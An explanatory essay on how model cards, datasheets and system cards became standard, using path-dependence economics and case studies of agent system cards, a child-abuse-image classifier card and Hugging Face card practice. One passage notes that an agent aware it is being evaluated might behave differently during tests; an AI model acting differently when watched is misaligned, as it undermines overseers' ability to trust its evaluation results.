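# Path Dependence in AI Documentation Formats: How Model Cards and System Cards Became Standard and What They Leave Out

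## AI documentation formats and the idea of path dependence

An AI documentation format is a recurring set of headings and questions for describing a dataset, a model or a deployed system. Developers publish the completed documents so that outsiders can judge what a system is for, how well it works and where it fails. The four common formats are the datasheet, the model card, the system card and the evaluation report. Most of the templates date from 2018 to 2023, when a typical model did one narrow job, but companies now fill them in for general-purpose systems. The formats may have lasted because they work or because everyone already uses them. Economists call the second possibility path dependence.

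### Four kinds of document

A datasheet answers a fixed set of questions about a dataset's origin, contents and recommended uses. The dataset's creators write it, normally when they release the data, for developers deciding whether to train or test a model on the data. The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet showing how each component performs under different test conditions.

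A model card covers one trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a one-to-two-page record with nine sections, which a developer would publish with the model. Its two example cards described a model that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments. The intended readers included engineers building products on the model, organisations choosing between models, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

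A system card describes a model as deployed, including its safeguards, its safety tests and the developer's reasons for releasing it. The developer writes it around the release date for customers, regulators and outside researchers. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 covered a product that combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller fallback versions and a router that chose among them. TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* notes that the term is still used loosely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses it for documents about a model's capabilities, its safety evaluations and the decision to deploy it.

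An evaluation report records a test's question, the exact version tested, the procedure, the results and the remaining uncertainty. The developer, an outside auditor or a government body may write one after the test, for readers who must decide whether to believe a claim. In TAIRC's example, a score of 82 per cent accuracy means little to these readers without the test data version, the prompt wording and the scoring method. In practice, developers often include such results as tables in a system card.

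All four are forms, and people reading a form rarely ask for information it doesn't request. They can easily notice an empty box under "Limitations", but if the template has no such box, nothing on the page looks wrong. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of car crash tests, where engineers introduced dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts. The earlier tests had no separate category for women, so no missing result stood out. Readers of AI documents have a similar problem. According to TAIRC, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, found that cards varied so much that readers had to work out for themselves whether missing information was unknown or merely left out. If the early designers omitted a heading that matters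 for safety, and the format then stuck, the gap could last for years without anyone deciding to keep it.

### David's keyboard and Arthur's model

The typewriter keyboard is the standard example of path dependence. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defined a path-dependent sequence of economic changes as one in which much earlier events, some of them largely due to chance, have an important influence on the eventual outcome. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error because his machine's typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s there were little more than 5,000 of these machines in the United States, and rival inventors had already built typewriters without the typebars that caused the jamming.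 One competing layout, the "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

QWERTY won anyway, and David attributed this to touch typing, which typists from the late 1880s learned on Remington's keyboard. An office's machines and a typist's training were each worth more when they matched, which David called technical interrelatedness. Each new office or typist that adopted QWERTY also made the system cheaper for the others, which gave it economies of scale. Retraining typists was expensive and rearranging a machine's keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

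The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this kind of story into algebra. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagined adopters who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Some of them like A better and some like B better. Each takes whichever option has the higher payoff at that moment:

payoff = the adopter's own preference + r × the number of existing users

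Here r is the value each existing user adds to a technology. If r is zero, everyone follows their own taste and the two technologies share the market. If r is positive and one technology gets far enough ahead, even people who prefer the other choose the leader.

Suppose a firm choosing a documentation format prefers format B to format A by 3 units, but each existing user adds 0.5 units to a format's value, and A has 7 more users than B. A's lead is worth 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 units, which exceeds 3, so the firm picks A against its own preference. With a lead of 6 it would have been indifferent, and with a lead of 5 it would have picked B. Every later firm with the same tastes also picks A, so the lead can only grow and the market is locked in to A.

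Chance affects which format wins through the order in which firms adopt. Suppose that firms preferring A and firms preferring B are equally common and have equally strong preferences. Each format starts with an even chance of taking the whole market. If A gets three users ahead just because of who happened to adopt first, its chance rises above 70 per cent. Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* credits Arthur with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions, where economists had treated this as a general rule.

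AI documentation probably resembles a less random case. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) described the pattern he thought was most common in practice. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and their equipment have adapted to it. His examples included the programming language FORTRAN. QWERTY may be another example. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout solved a temporary problem of 1873 about as well as its designers' resources allowed.

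The prediction of Arthur's model depends on r, and it is not obvious that r is large for documentation. Mitchell and colleagues expected that if model cards became standard, prospective users could compare one model with another. But that benefit goes to readers, while developers choose the format. A developer gains from using the common format only if customers, platforms or regulators reward it for doing so. If they do not, r is close to zero for the developer, and the model predicts no lock-in.

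### The objection that persistence proves little

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, objects that a standard's survival does not show that anyone made a mistake. An old standard may be as good as its rivals, or the cost of switching may exceed the gain. The paper names three claims of very different strength that they thought the literature had confused.

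*First-degree* path dependence means only that an early choice had lasting effects. Someone who parts their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In *second-degree* path dependence, people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better at the time. In *third-degree* path dependence, the outcome is inferior, and people knew, or know now, of a feasible way to do better but have not taken it. The order of the headings on a model card is presumably first-degree. A heading that the designers left out in 2018 because no one foresaw the risk is second-degree. An omission is third-degree only if people recognise the gap, have a feasible way to close it, and still leave it open.

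Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that third-degree cases last. Arthur had given an example in which technology A pays the first adopter 10 and B pays only 4, but B's payoff rises three times as fast and overtakes A's after thirty adoptions. Adopters who look only at the current payoff all choose A, and end up worse off than if they had all chosen B. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that somebody would see the profit in B, and that its owner could subsidise early users and recover the money from later ones. By their arithmetic, if 100 adopters were expected, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 units on these subsidies, compared with 1,450 for A's owner.

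This argument is weaker for model cards than for video recorders because it depends on someone owning the better technology and profiting when people switch to it. The researchers who proposed the AI templates published them for anyone to use, so no one would profit from steering developers towards a better set of headings. Arthur's assumption that the competing technologies have no sponsor fits this case rather well.

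The critics had a stronger case against the keyboard example itself. According to *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry by the economic historian Puffert, they showed that David's evidence for the rival Dvorak layout rested on dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at two to six per cent at most. Liebowitz and Margolis similarly argued that VHS beat Sony's Betamax because its larger cassette recorded for longer and buyers wanted to tape whole films. In 2009 laboratory experiments recounted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, though a laboratory session can hardly reproduce decades of habit and training.

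None of this refutes David's account of how QWERTY came to dominate. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of typing instruction, and that real adopters seldom have the foresight their argument requires. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that a process is path dependent when it cannot escape the effects of its own history, and that market failure is a separate matter. He seems to be right, but then even a convincing history of how model cards spread would not show whether anyone would be better off with another format.

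### A test for lock-in and two rival explanations

*Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) criticises scholars of organisations for mostly using "path dependence" as a metaphor, and argues that the term should mean more than persistence. It divides the process into an open phase, a phase in which self-reinforcement narrows the options, and a final phase in which organisations keep reproducing the old pattern even when more efficient alternatives are available. Together with the objection from Liebowitz and Margolis, this scheme gives a three-part test, and a documentation format should pass all three parts before we apply the term "lock-in" to it.

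1. **A contingent early choice.** Other formats were available, and the circumstances of the moment did much to settle which one people took up.
2. **A reinforcing process.** Each adoption made the next one more likely, because it raised the value of the format or the cost of departing from it.
3. **Persistence after a better option is known.** People can point to a superior and workable format, and the old one continues regardless.

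Sydow and colleagues allow that a contingent path can be started by a deliberate strategy as well as by chance, as long as the outcome is still open at the time. For AI documents, it stayed open for a good while. *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches* (Micheli, Hupont and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 2,200 papers and found 36 full, original proposals for documenting data or AI. It also quoted a recent judgement that no agreed format existed for recording where a dataset came from. At least for datasets, then, no format had yet become dominant.

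The reinforcing process needs separate evidence, because a format can spread without one. *Path dependency and contingency* (Understanding Society, 2012) quotes James Mahoney's definitions, which distinguish self-reinforcing sequences from reactive ones, in which each event merely causes the next. A legislator who copies a template because it was available has reacted to it. If the resulting law then gives every developer a reason to use that template, the process has started to become self-reinforcing.

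The hardest part of establishing path dependence will be showing that a format persisted after people knew of a better one. This requires a specific alternative, some idea of how hard it would be to switch, and a reason to think that the people who keep the old format are not simply right to keep it. Medicine offers a comparison, since the way researchers report clinical trials has changed.

Two other explanations could account for the same persistence without any lock-in. One is that developers keep a format because it leaves them discretion, as the model card did from the start. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that their sections were not meant to be exhaustive and that developers might tailor them. A developer could define the intended uses as broadly or as narrowly as it liked, and did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques. They also conceded that disclosing information about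 training data might not be possible in practice. Each of these clauses had a sensible reason, since few developers would have adopted a voluntary format that required them to reveal trade secrets, but the clauses also make the format easy for developers to keep.

The other explanation is that the format serves its purpose, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect of any standard that survives in open competition. A short, familiar document that helps an engineer choose the right model for a job may be worth keeping even if a safety researcher learns very little from it.

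These explanations imply different responses to a proposal for a better format. If developers are locked in, they would gladly switch as long as their competitors and readers switched too. If they value discretion, they would resist the new format even when everyone could switch at once, or they would adopt it and write little under the awkward headings. If the old format does its job, readers with decisions to make would already be finding what they need in it and would have little use for a new one.

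## What the original templates asked for

The model card grew out of evidence that face analysis software worked badly for some people. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers went on to measure how such systems performed on different groups. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites one result, that three commercial gender classifiers were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33 per cent on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues complained that the documents supplied with such models, if any, gave buyers very little warning. The errors came to light only after companies had put the models to use and affected people had reported their experiences.

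A single accuracy figure can hide a high error rate for a small group. Suppose a program errs 1 per cent of the time on nine-tenths of the people in a test and 33 per cent of the time on the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 33 = 4.2 per cent, so the developer can truthfully advertise almost 96 per cent accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted disaggregated evaluation, with separate results for each group and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, since it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men.

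### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues posted their paper in 2018 and presented it at a conference in January 2019. Their card has nine headings: Model Details, Intended Use, Factors, Metrics, Evaluation Data, Training Data, Quantitative Analyses, Ethical Considerations, and Caveats and Recommendations. They expected a card to run only a page or two, with little under most headings, as their card for a smile detector shows.

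*Model Details* gives the developers (researchers at Google and the University of Toronto), year, version number and type of model. Under *Intended Use*, they list adding cartoon smiles to photos, describing pictures to blind people and automatically finding photos of smiling people. They rule out using the detector to read emotions, because annotators labelled the training photos by appearance alone.

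*Factors* is the most original part of the template. The developer lists the groups and conditions that could plausibly affect performance, then the ones it tested, and explains any difference. For the smile detector, the plausible factors were gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. Only gender and age were tested, because no public collection of smiling faces had labels for the rest. Evidence about skin colour had inspired the format, but this card, published when the format was introduced, had no results for skin colour. Readers could see the omission because the two lists appeared side by side. This partly addresses the problem of the missing box, though only for factors the developer has thought of.

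The next headings cover measurement. A smile detector can find a smile that isn't there or miss one that is. Under *Metrics*, Mitchell and colleagues chose four error rates based on counts of these mistakes. *Evaluation Data* and *Training Data* both name CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, with one portion for training and another for testing. *Quantitative Analyses* gives the results. When the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, and it missed more of the real smiles of men in general. Mitchell and colleagues suggested further training with images of older men, and thought the detector might best suit an app that collects "fun moments".

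*Ethical Considerations* covers sensitive data, possible effects on people's health or safety, and steps the developer took to reduce harm. If developers could not determine a risk, Mitchell and colleagues wanted them to write that they had considered it and that it remained unknown. *Caveats and Recommendations* covers any concerns not addressed in the other sections. For the smile detector, these included the missing data on skin type and the use of only two gender categories.

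The other example card described a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, built by Jigsaw, a sister company of Google. Real comments contain more abuse aimed at some groups than at others, which makes a fair comparison difficult, so the testers used artificial sentences that differed only in the identity term, such as "gay" or "lesbian". Version 1 had done badly on several of these terms, and version 5 performed much more evenly across them. Mitchell and colleagues printed both sets of results in one card to show how much a model can change between versions, and they advised developers to update the card with each release.

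### Datasheets and the other formats of 2018

Gebru and several co-authors circulated a first draft of the datasheet in March 2018, months before the model card. Its questions, which number more than fifty in the January 2020 version, fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Dataset creators have to state, among other things, who paid for the work, how much the crowdworkers earned, whether the people in the data consented and could withdraw consent, and which tasks the data should not be used for.

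The groups roughly follow the order in which people build a dataset. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read every question before collecting anything, so that they could still change their plans, and they opposed automated datasheets for the same reason. They meant the datasheet to influence the creators' decisions as well as inform readers. Developers write a model card later, once the model is finished.

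Gebru and colleagues spent about a year revising the questions, partly by watching product teams at two large American technology companies try to answer them. An early draft had a section called "Legal and Ethical Considerations", but product teams tended to avoid these questions when they were grouped together, so Gebru and colleagues moved them into the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. The model card still has a separate *Ethical Considerations* section, which this evidence suggests product teams are most likely to skip. The evidence is thin because the paper gives no counts, but hardly anyone else tested a template on its future users and reported the problems.

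The list of fifty questions has gaps. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out that the maintenance questions do not specifically cover the security of the dataset. Dataset creators also answer some questions better than others. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that they covered uses most fully and the collection and processing of the data least.

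In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed Data Statements for language data, where the native language or social background of the people who labelled the text may matter, as Gebru and colleagues note. The same year, researchers at IBM proposed FactSheets, in which a supplier describes an AI service and states, among other things, whether the service's datasets have datasheets.

The FactSheet describes a service, which is closer than a single trained model to what AI companies sell in 2026. Several research groups published templates within a year of one another, and the one that became best known describes a trained model. That outcome is a reasonable candidate for the contingent early choice that the test for lock-in requires.

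### Exceptions for developers

Mitchell and colleagues allowed developers to withhold details of their training data as well as their techniques. In the template's summary, the note under *Training Data* begins, "May not be possible to provide in practice." The data might be proprietary, or the developer might have signed a non-disclosure agreement. In such cases, Mitchell and colleagues still asked for at least basic details of how the data was distributed over groups of people.

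"Model Cards for Model Reporting" uses the training data exception in its own toxicity card, one of the first two model cards ever published. The training data entry begins with the word "Proprietary", then mentions comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, explains that crowdworkers labelled them, and defines "toxic". This is useful, but it omits the distribution over groups, which the paper set as the minimum when fuller details could not be given. A reader who had not studied the paper could not have known from the card that this was missing. Laws requiring some developers to describe their training data came years later.

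The datasheet is similarly flexible. Gebru and colleagues did not intend their questions to be "complete or prescriptive", and they told creators to omit any that did not apply. They warned that an honest datasheet might expose a company to legal risk. They also expected companies to write datasheets only if the task fitted their existing procedures, which in some cases would mean recording less. Google had already released a shorter "data card" with one of its image collections. The people promoting these formats therefore accepted less detail from the start so that more companies would adopt them.

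Mitchell and colleagues admitted from the start that their list was incomplete and that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty. They also doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They proposed combining cards with other checks, such as third-party audits, hostile testing by outsiders and better ways for users to report problems. Most of those checks need someone other than the developer to carry them out, and a company can adopt the card without them.

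### What the model card took for granted

Both example models were supervised, meaning they had learned from examples labelled by people. Each output could be compared with a correct answer, so an error rate could be calculated. Mitchell and colleagues thought their framework would suit any trained model. They suggested comparing translation quality or speech recognition errors across groups, but those systems also each do one job with a recognisable right answer.

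The template also depends on the developer knowing what people will use the model for. One sample exclusion is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", a token being a word or part of a word. A developer can write such an exclusion only if the model's range of uses is narrow enough to have limits. Mitchell and colleagues allowed for models "developed with general or specific tasks in mind", though their example of a general task was recognising plants from anywhere in the world.

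The results in a card apply to one version of a model. The advice to update cards makes this less of a weakness, but the approach still assumes that behaviour changes only when the developer releases something new. The comparisons are mainly between groups of people. The paper also discusses cameras, microphones, lighting and humidity, so a developer who followed it closely would also compare results across equipment and conditions.

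Finally, the developer writes the card, which gives outsiders an address for questions but has no heading for their findings. Mitchell and colleagues meant the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks. The nine sections have no prompt for the result of that review, who carried it out, or what would have led them to reject the model, though this omission matters little for a smile detector.

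### A model card for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, often using software tools and sometimes handing parts of it to copies of itself. Claude Fable 5.2 can work this way, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents it as a model for the hardest technical work. The table fills in the template's nine sections for Claude Fable 5.2 as a developer might, with invented entries where the template leaves the choice open.

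| Section | Possible entry for Claude Fable 5.2 | How the heading copes |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Anthropic; November 2026; version 5.2; large language model | Works, but one model is on offer in two forms |
| Intended Use | Difficult work in coding, finance and science; open to all users | Vague, since it excludes very little |
| Factors | User's language; effort setting; approval rules; use of subagents | Still useful, but the list has no natural end |
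| Metrics | Share of tasks completed; time and cost per task | Works for tasks with checkable answers |
| Evaluation Data | Names and versions of the tests | Works for the tests, less so for a customer's own files and tools |
| Training Data | "Proprietary", with a sentence on the kinds of source | The exception permits almost any answer |
| Quantitative Analyses | Scores for each test and setting | Works as a table, with most combinations empty |
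| Ethical Considerations | Possible misuse in biology and cybersecurity; safeguards against it | Vague, because one heading covers most of a safety assessment |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Everything else | Overloaded |

Even the version number does not identify which safeguards apply. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, for organisations that apply for access. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding versions, Fable's safeguards stop it from doing certain high-risk tasks, while Mythos has more permissive ones. Whether the model will help with a particular piece of security research therefore depends on the configuration, which a card for the model alone would leave out.

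Updates are easier to handle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate document covering an October update to two existing models, much as Mitchell and colleagues recommended.

The *Intended Use* section has lost more of its usefulness. Anthropic reports that before release the new models helped engineers with large software migrations, designed three working electronic devices and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. No reasonable list of intended uses would have included all of these or shown a reader which uses to avoid. The exclusions that still make sense concern deliberate misuse, and safeguards prevent that better than a note in a card would.

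The *Factors* section is difficult because there are so many combinations to test. The smile detector had two gender categories and two age categories, which makes four groups. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for customers, discusses how much effort the model spends, when it needs a person's approval and how it uses subagents. Four effort levels, three approval rules and a choice of working with or without subagents, for example, would make 24 settings. Testing each in ten languages would make 240, without counting differences in what the agent is connected to, such as a company's email. A developer has to pick a few of these, so the template's question about why the tested factors differ from the relevant ones is more useful now than it was in 2018.

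Other facts have no obvious place in the 2018 template. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions, unintended communication between agents, monitorability (how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions) and tests by outside evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) adds a change log, and both cards cover the company's internal deployment of the models. A developer using the 2018 template could put all of this under *Ethical Considerations* or *Caveats and Recommendations*, since Mitchell and colleagues invited additions, but no prompt would lead the developer to do so.

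One of these missing facts, whether the system can tell that it is being tested, affects how to read the rest of the card. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists among OpenAI's main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A smile detector cannot recognise a test, so its results are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves on similar photos. An agent that can recognise a test might behave differently during one, so even an accurate table under *Quantitative Analyses* might be a poor guide to what it does at work.

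### A child-safety classifier that fits the format

The old template still works well for models that have a narrow job, a known use, a fixed launch version and outputs that people can check against labels. Mitchell and colleagues would have been familiar with this kind of model. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for one, a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images. The card's headings include dataset composition, demographic performance, intended uses and known limitations.

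Platforms can already find known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of material that investigators have verified. A classifier estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse. OpenAI built its classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US non-profit that receives reports of such material and could provide access to controlled data from past cases.

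The most important result came from breaking down detection rates by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3 per cent of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, the classifier would miss nearly four in ten abusive images tagged as Black. An overall detection rate could have hidden this gap, as it did with the face analysis programs. A platform that knows about the gap can lower its threshold for flagging images or send more of them to human reviewers, and OpenAI knows where the classifier needs work.

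OpenAI listed other weaknesses too. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. The card also explains why precision, the share of flagged images that really show abuse, can differ greatly between a test and a working platform.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier catches 90 per cent of abusive images and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On a platform where 100 of 10,000 images are abusive, it flags 90 of them along with 99 harmless images, so about half of its flags are right. On a platform where only 100 in a million are abusive, it flags the same number of abusive images along with 9,999 harmless ones, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. The classifier's error rates are the same on both platforms, but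 the second needs far more reviewers to check the flags.

OpenAI also estimated performance on images uploaded by users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, which agrees with OpenAI's own figure of "about twice". Early users measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. At one company, fal, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

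Some of the praise for this card comes from interested parties. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the model card paper, co-wrote the article by Rodriguez and colleagues, and ROOST, which makes free safety software, was OpenAI's launch partner. Still, the 61.3 per cent figure is hardly flattering to OpenAI. The sole-author assumption fits worst, because an outsider cannot easily repeat a test on images that are illegal to possess. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had suggested in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that a trusted organisation keep a secure set of verified images, run developers' models on it, and return results by group in a standard form for the card. OpenAI also called for shared, independent benchmarks.

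The same article tries to explain why no company had published such a card before, although cards had become normal elsewhere. Fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse material existed, customers had little choice, and switching was expensive, so a supplier gained little by being open. Going first was also risky, since imperfect figures look bad when no competitor has published any. In Arthur's model, this suggests that *r* is positive for developers as well as readers, because publishing a card is less risky for a company once its rivals have done the same. The evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from the experience of people who campaign for model cards. OpenAI may have found it easier to go first because it offers the classifier free to approved organisations and has no sales to lose.

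On 17 November, the day after the classifier's card appeared, OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card, which has sections on internal deployment, safeguards and threat modelling. The company evidently felt free to change the headings when the product changed, which counts against the idea that developers are stuck with the nine sections of 2018. If anything is locked in, it is more likely the practice of developers writing about their own products and publishing around the time of release, as OpenAI did with both documents.

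## How model-sharing platforms made the model card a default

Hugging Face runs a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists publish AI models for other people to download. Developers can describe each model in a text file named README.md. Programmers were adding README files to their software long before anyone proposed model cards. Hugging Face shows this file on the model's page under the label "Model Card". It does not check the file's contents, as Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. A developer who uploads a model with a two-line README has therefore published a model card, perhaps without having heard of the 2018 proposal.

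The name spread quickly under this arrangement. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted 74,970 model repositories on the site on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (about 43 per cent) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. It is much less clear that the 2018 template spread with the name.

### From a proposal to a web page

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues had given developers nine headings and two worked examples to copy by hand. In 2022 Mitchell and two co-authors released an updated template in Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, along with an annotated version and a tool for writing cards without programming. According to Hugging Face's *User Studies*, they chose the headings by listing the sections that recurred in about a hundred of the most downloaded cards and combining them with the structure of the card for BLOOM,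 a large language model. They then tried the result on eight people, including two machine learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. Most said they would write the sections in the order the survey had listed them.

This is a small example of self-reinforcement, since headings that were already common went into the template for new cards. But the designers also added a section called *Bias, Risks and Limitations*, although few existing cards had a "Risks" subsection. Study participants found this section the hardest to write, so Hugging Face supplied default wording based on popular cards for similar models. This gave inexperienced developers a start, but it also let them fill in the section without examining their own model. Hugging Face also used the templates to generate cards for the 200 most downloaded models.

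Hugging Face's current *Annotated Model Card Template* differs somewhat from the nine sections of 2018. It places *Factors* and *Metrics* inside *Evaluation* and adds sections on environmental impact and on how to run the model. An optional *Societal Impact Assessment* includes questions about whether the model is safe for children and whether anyone has tested it for depictions of violence. Hugging Face recommends disaggregated evaluation in the instructions but admits that developers mostly use the *Evaluation* section for aggregate scores.

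### Where a change becomes expensive

Suppose somebody wants model cards to report tests for misuse in cyberattacks. They could add a heading for these tests to one card by typing a line of text, or to the default template by editing one file. Hugging Face's *Repository Cards* explains that the company's software library builds new cards from the default template unless the developer supplies another, so a heading added there would soon start to appear on new cards, while old cards would stay as they were.

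The first difficulty is the metadata, a block of labelled fields at the top of the README that software can read. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes fields for the licence, language, training datasets, base model and intended task. The site uses these fields to filter search results. The task field also determines which demonstration appears on the model's page and which programming interface runs the model. Many software libraries add metadata automatically when a developer uploads a model. To add a field for cyberattack tests, Hugging Face would have to choose its name and permitted values, write code to display it, get the makers of those libraries to support it, and decide how to treat the many models with nothing to report.

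Card-writing tools have the same division between fixed fields and free-form text. skops' *Model Cards for scikit-learn* says that the tool writes the metadata, which users will almost never need to edit, and that the text below it can follow any structure they like.

Hugging Face modelled its first metadata format for test results on the one used by Papers with Code, a site that ranked models by their scores, so that results could go straight onto the rankings. It has since introduced a simpler format that requires only a dataset, a task and a score, with optional notes on how the test was set up. Anyone can propose a result for any model, and a badge marks scores from a verified run on Hugging Face's own computers. The model's page therefore has a place for outsiders' findings, which the 2018 template did not provide.

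Hugging Face used to assume that a model with a certain configuration file worked with its Transformers library. Developers of repositories created after August 2024 have to name the library themselves. Older repositories apparently kept the old rule, presumably because many pages depended on it.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the owner of a standard can get people to switch. Hugging Face comes close to being such an owner on its own site, where it can rewrite the template, change the fields and even write cards for other people's models.

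A model-sharing platform has less control over its model card fields once other organisations' software reads them too. Many companies keep inventories of their software components, called bills of materials, so that they can trace a faulty part. CycloneDX, a common format for these inventories, has included a model card structure since 2023. A new field in such a format is useful only if both the programs that write inventories and those that read them support it. This is an example of what David called technical interrelatedness, which he described between typists and keyboards.

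However, providing a tool does not by itself make a format standard. Google released a Model Card Toolkit for producing cards from code, but when Bhat and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub, they found only one model repository that used it.

### What developers write under the label

Liang and colleagues searched all 32,111 cards for keywords that indicate particular sections. The table shows the share of cards with each section, both across the whole site and among the 100 most downloaded models.

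| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A keyword search can miss limitations described in unusual words, but such misses are unlikely to explain a gap this large between the coverage of training and the coverage of limitations. The cards averaged only 191 words. Over time, the training and environmental sections became more common and the others rarer.

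Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 contained standard text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two programs that build a model and write part of its card. The programs could fill in this section because they had measured the emissions. It is harder to see how a program could fill in a section on limitations unless somebody had looked for them first.

Bhat and colleagues read 132 documents and answered 22 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it mentioned uses to avoid. Fifty were popular Hugging Face cards, 24 were cards that developers had chosen to write on GitHub, and 28 came from companies. The other 30 were ordinary GitHub README files that never mentioned model cards. On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much of the recommended information as the README files. The voluntary GitHub cards and the company cards contained more, though developers who seek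 out a format are probably more careful to begin with. Of all 132 documents, only 35 per cent discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10 per cent gave measurements to support the discussion.

Section names vary, as the contents do. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading companies' models, and found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. A person can guess that "Intended Use" and "How to use" are related, but a program comparing thousands of cards needs a rule for every variant.

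More than 90 per cent of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test scores. About 65 per cent addressed safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 20 per cent addressed interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. These shares are far higher than those Liang and colleagues found in 2022, but the samples and methods differ too much for the comparison to show that cards have improved.

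Mamirov and colleagues also had language models search for public documentation on 50 models and score each model's documentation out of 100, with the most weight on safety. Deception, hallucinations and child safety were worth four points each, so the 50 models could lose up to 200 points in total on each. They lost 148 on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. These totals probably overstate the problem, because the 50 included vision models, for which a missing deception test may not matter much.

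*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) lists 43 ethical requirements, mostly drawn from published AI guidelines. The 2018 model card template covers 20 of them and IBM's FactSheet covers 24. Five cards that earlier research had praised covered 13 between them, and five cards for trending models covered 11. All ten described the quality of the training or test results, but none explained how users could interpret the model's predictions. Ten cards are a small sample, but the template's gaps account for only part of what these cards leave out.

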